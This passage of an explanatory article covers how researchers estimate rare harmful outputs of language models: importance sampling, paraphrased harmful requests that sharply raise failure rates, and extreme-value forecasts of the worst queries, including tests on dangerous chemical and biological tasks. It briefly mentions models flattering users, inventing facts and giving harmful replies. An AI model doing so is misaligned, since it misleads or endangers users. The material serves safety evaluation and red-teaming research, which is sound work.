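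(1/k) Σᵢ h(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the reply's weight. A reply that the second model gives 200 times as often as the target does has a weight of 1/200. The estimate is right on average because the second model gives reply x with probability q(x), and q(x) × p(x)/q(x) = p(x).

If 20% of the second model's replies are harmful, 500 draws contain about 100 harmful replies. In the simplest case, the second model is 200 times as likely as the target to produce each harmful reply, so each has a weight of 0.001/0.2 = 0.005. The estimate is then 100 × 0.005/500 = 0.001, which is the target's true rate. The number of harmful replies would typically differ from 100 by about nine, so the estimate would be off by about 9%. Plain sampling would need about 125,000 draws to be that precise.

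Angell and colleagues report a smaller but useful reduction in sampling. Their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer draws to match the estimates from plain sampling, and 500 draws were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. They also tried the method on leading questions that push a model towards flattering the user or inventing facts. The advantage over plain sampling was larger when the bad behaviour was rarer.

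The estimates below one in 10,000 are harder to trust because the researchers checked their results against 10,000 plain draws and left out requests for which those draws contained no harmful replies. Even ten harmful replies in 10,000 draws give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.05% to 0.18% for the true rate.

Importance sampling also has three requirements:

- **Access to probabilities.** The tester has to calculate how likely each reply is under both models. Angell and colleagues' version needs the target's weights, the numbers that training has set, so outsiders cannot use it on a model that is available only as a chat service.
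- **Shared support.** The second model must be able to produce every harmful reply that the target can. If it gives some harmful reply a probability of zero, that reply never appears, and the estimate stays too low however many draws the tester makes. A cutoff rule such as top-k could cause this.
- **A reliable judge.** As in plain sampling, even a low rate of false alarms can greatly inflate the estimate for a rare failure, and more draws won't help.

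### When the weights mislead

In the simple example, the second model made every harmful reply more common by the same factor. Suppose instead that the target can fail in two ways, each 0.05% of the time. The second model fails in the first way 19.99% of the time and in the second way 0.01%.

In 500 draws, there is a 95% chance that the second kind of failure never appears. If it doesn't appear, the estimate is about 0.0005, half the true value. If it appears once, its weight is 0.0005/0.0001 = 5, which adds 5/500 = 0.01 to the estimate and makes it about ten times too high. The average over many repetitions is still correct, but a tester who runs the procedure once will probably get an estimate that is too low. They couldn't tell this from the sample, because the 100 or so failures they see all have the same small weight.

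*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calls this under-coverage. Long replies make it worse because a reply's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the target gives each token a probability 5% higher than the second model does, a 100-token reply has a weight of 1.05¹⁰⁰, about 130.

Researchers tested importance sampling on events as rare as one in a billion. Plain sampling would need about 100 billion runs to estimate such a probability to within 10%. To get reliable true values, they chose events whose chances can be calculated from the model's own token probabilities, such as a particular token appearing in a short text. At each step of a text generated by plain sampling, the model gives the chosen token a probability of coming next. Adding up these probabilities until the token first appears, then averaging the totals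 over many texts, estimates its chance of appearing, even if it never appears in any of them.

With 128 draws per estimate, 95% of the estimates for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, were typically within a factor of 15 of the true value. That is imprecise, but enough to distinguish one in a billion from one in a million. Preparing the second model takes computation, so the method is worthwhile only for rare events. For three common words that appeared together 0.7% of the time, the whole procedure took about 146 times as much computation as plain sampling. For three words that appeared together about four times in a million, it took one-eleventh as much computation as plain sampling.

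These tests provide little evidence about harmful advice, which is much harder to define than the presence of a word. Both models were also small, and the gains were generally lower on the larger one, Gemma-2 (2.6 billion parameters).

An earlier study, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), took on a simpler problem, estimating how often a model with one to four layers would output a particular token next. The models ran at temperature 0, so all the randomness came from the inputs, such as random strings of Spanish words. Wu and Hilton found the true probabilities, between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, by running about four billion inputs. With only 65,536 runs, importance sampling over inputs worked better than extrapolating from the models' internal activations, and both beat plain sampling.

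But importance sampling over inputs works only if the search finds an input that triggers the output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed to make this search practically impossible. The probability of a given output is still easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied the same small models. For the rarest tokens, the search over inputs often found nothing and gave an estimate of zero, while one of the extrapolation methods tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own estimator often did better than the overestimating one when the evaluation penalized overestimates and underestimates equally, but the overestimating one could do better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. Someone deciding whether a catastrophic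 failure is rare enough to accept may reasonably prefer an estimator that tends to overestimate.

### The same request in other words

Each of these estimates applies to one exact wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 of their harmful requests, without trying to defeat the models' safeguards. Rewording often changed the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst paraphrase. Llama-3.1-8B's rose from about one in eight million to 28%.

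Because picking the worst of 25 estimates can exaggerate the change, the researchers drew 100 new replies by plain sampling for each of 100 requests, using both the original wording and the worst paraphrase. These are the shares of requests that got at least one harmful reply:

| Model | Original wording | Worst paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

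The effect is therefore real, and it can make an accurate estimate for one wording almost useless for predicting how often users will see a failure. Suppose people use Phi-4's 25 paraphrases of the xenophobia request equally often. If one produced a harmful reply with probability 0.19 and the other 24 never did, the average probability would still be 0.19/25, or about 0.8%. That is about 8,000 times the estimate for the original wording. A tester with a limited budget may learn more from rough estimates for many wordings than from a precise estimate for one.

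### Forecasting the worst of many requests

A developer can't test every request that users will send, but the highest failure probabilities measured in a test may indicate how high they will go among untested requests. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, can be used to extrapolate from one to the other. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest of many independent values tends towards one of three families, much as the distribution of their sum tends towards a bell curve.

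Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, assume that one of these families, the Gumbel distribution, applies. They convert each query's probability p of producing the bad behaviour into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises as p rises. Under their assumption, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ falls along a straight line for high values of ψ. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

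Suppose a test of 1,000 queries gives a line on which one query in 100 scores above −2 and one in 1,000 scores above −1. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then adds 1 to the highest score:

| Queries | Highest score to expect | Probability for that query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2 | 0.06% |
| 1,000 | −1 | 6.6% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 37% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 69% |

Every query in the test produced the behaviour less than 10% of the time, but the forecast is that 100,000 queries will include one that usually produces it.

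To test such forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 queries asking for help with each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological tasks. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when going from 900 queries to 90,000. Some misses were large enough to bring the average error across all the tests to 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. About a third of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

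In most of these tests, p was the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which a model can calculate in a single pass, but a real harmful answer can take many forms. In a smaller test that sampled replies and searched them for a telling keyword, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. Importance sampling could reduce the computation needed for such estimates.

The worst query is not the only source of risk. If query i has probability pᵢ and each query gets one reply, the chance of at least one bad reply is

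1 − Π(1 − pᵢ),

where Π means multiplying over all the queries. This can be close to 100% even if every pᵢ is tiny. For seven million queries with a one-in-a-million chance each, it is 99.9%. Jones and colleagues forecast this quantity too, using the extended line for the rare queries missing from the test.

Without fitting a line, Angell and colleagues forecast the chance that the worst of n new queries has a probability above τ. Their formula is 1 − Fⁿ, where F is the share of tested queries with a probability of at most τ. It worked well on their paraphrases, but they used 30% of the paraphrases to predict the other 70%, so most of those they predicted were closely related to ones they had tested. The formula also always gives a zero chance of a query worse than the worst one tested, because F is then 1.

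### Requests that the test did not include

The forecasts assume that the tested queries and the users' queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when this assumption is false. They suggest building tests from past usage or a small trial release, but acknowledge that people looking for weaknesses may change their requests in response to the model. If a new phrasing raises the failure probability from one in a million to one in five, a line fitted to earlier queries will not predict the increase.

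A forecast can fail even if the distribution of queries stays the same. Suppose one query in 100,000 is of an especially dangerous kind. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of containing none, in which case the fitted line describes only the ordinary queries. A million user queries will contain about ten of the dangerous kind.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested such forecasts on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. A straight-line forecast can also be too high or too low if the true curve bends.

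They change the model instead of the forecasting method. They fine-tune it so that its highest scores fall closer to the line, with a safeguard against making it riskier. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced it by a median factor of 3.3 for the small model Qwen3-0.6B.
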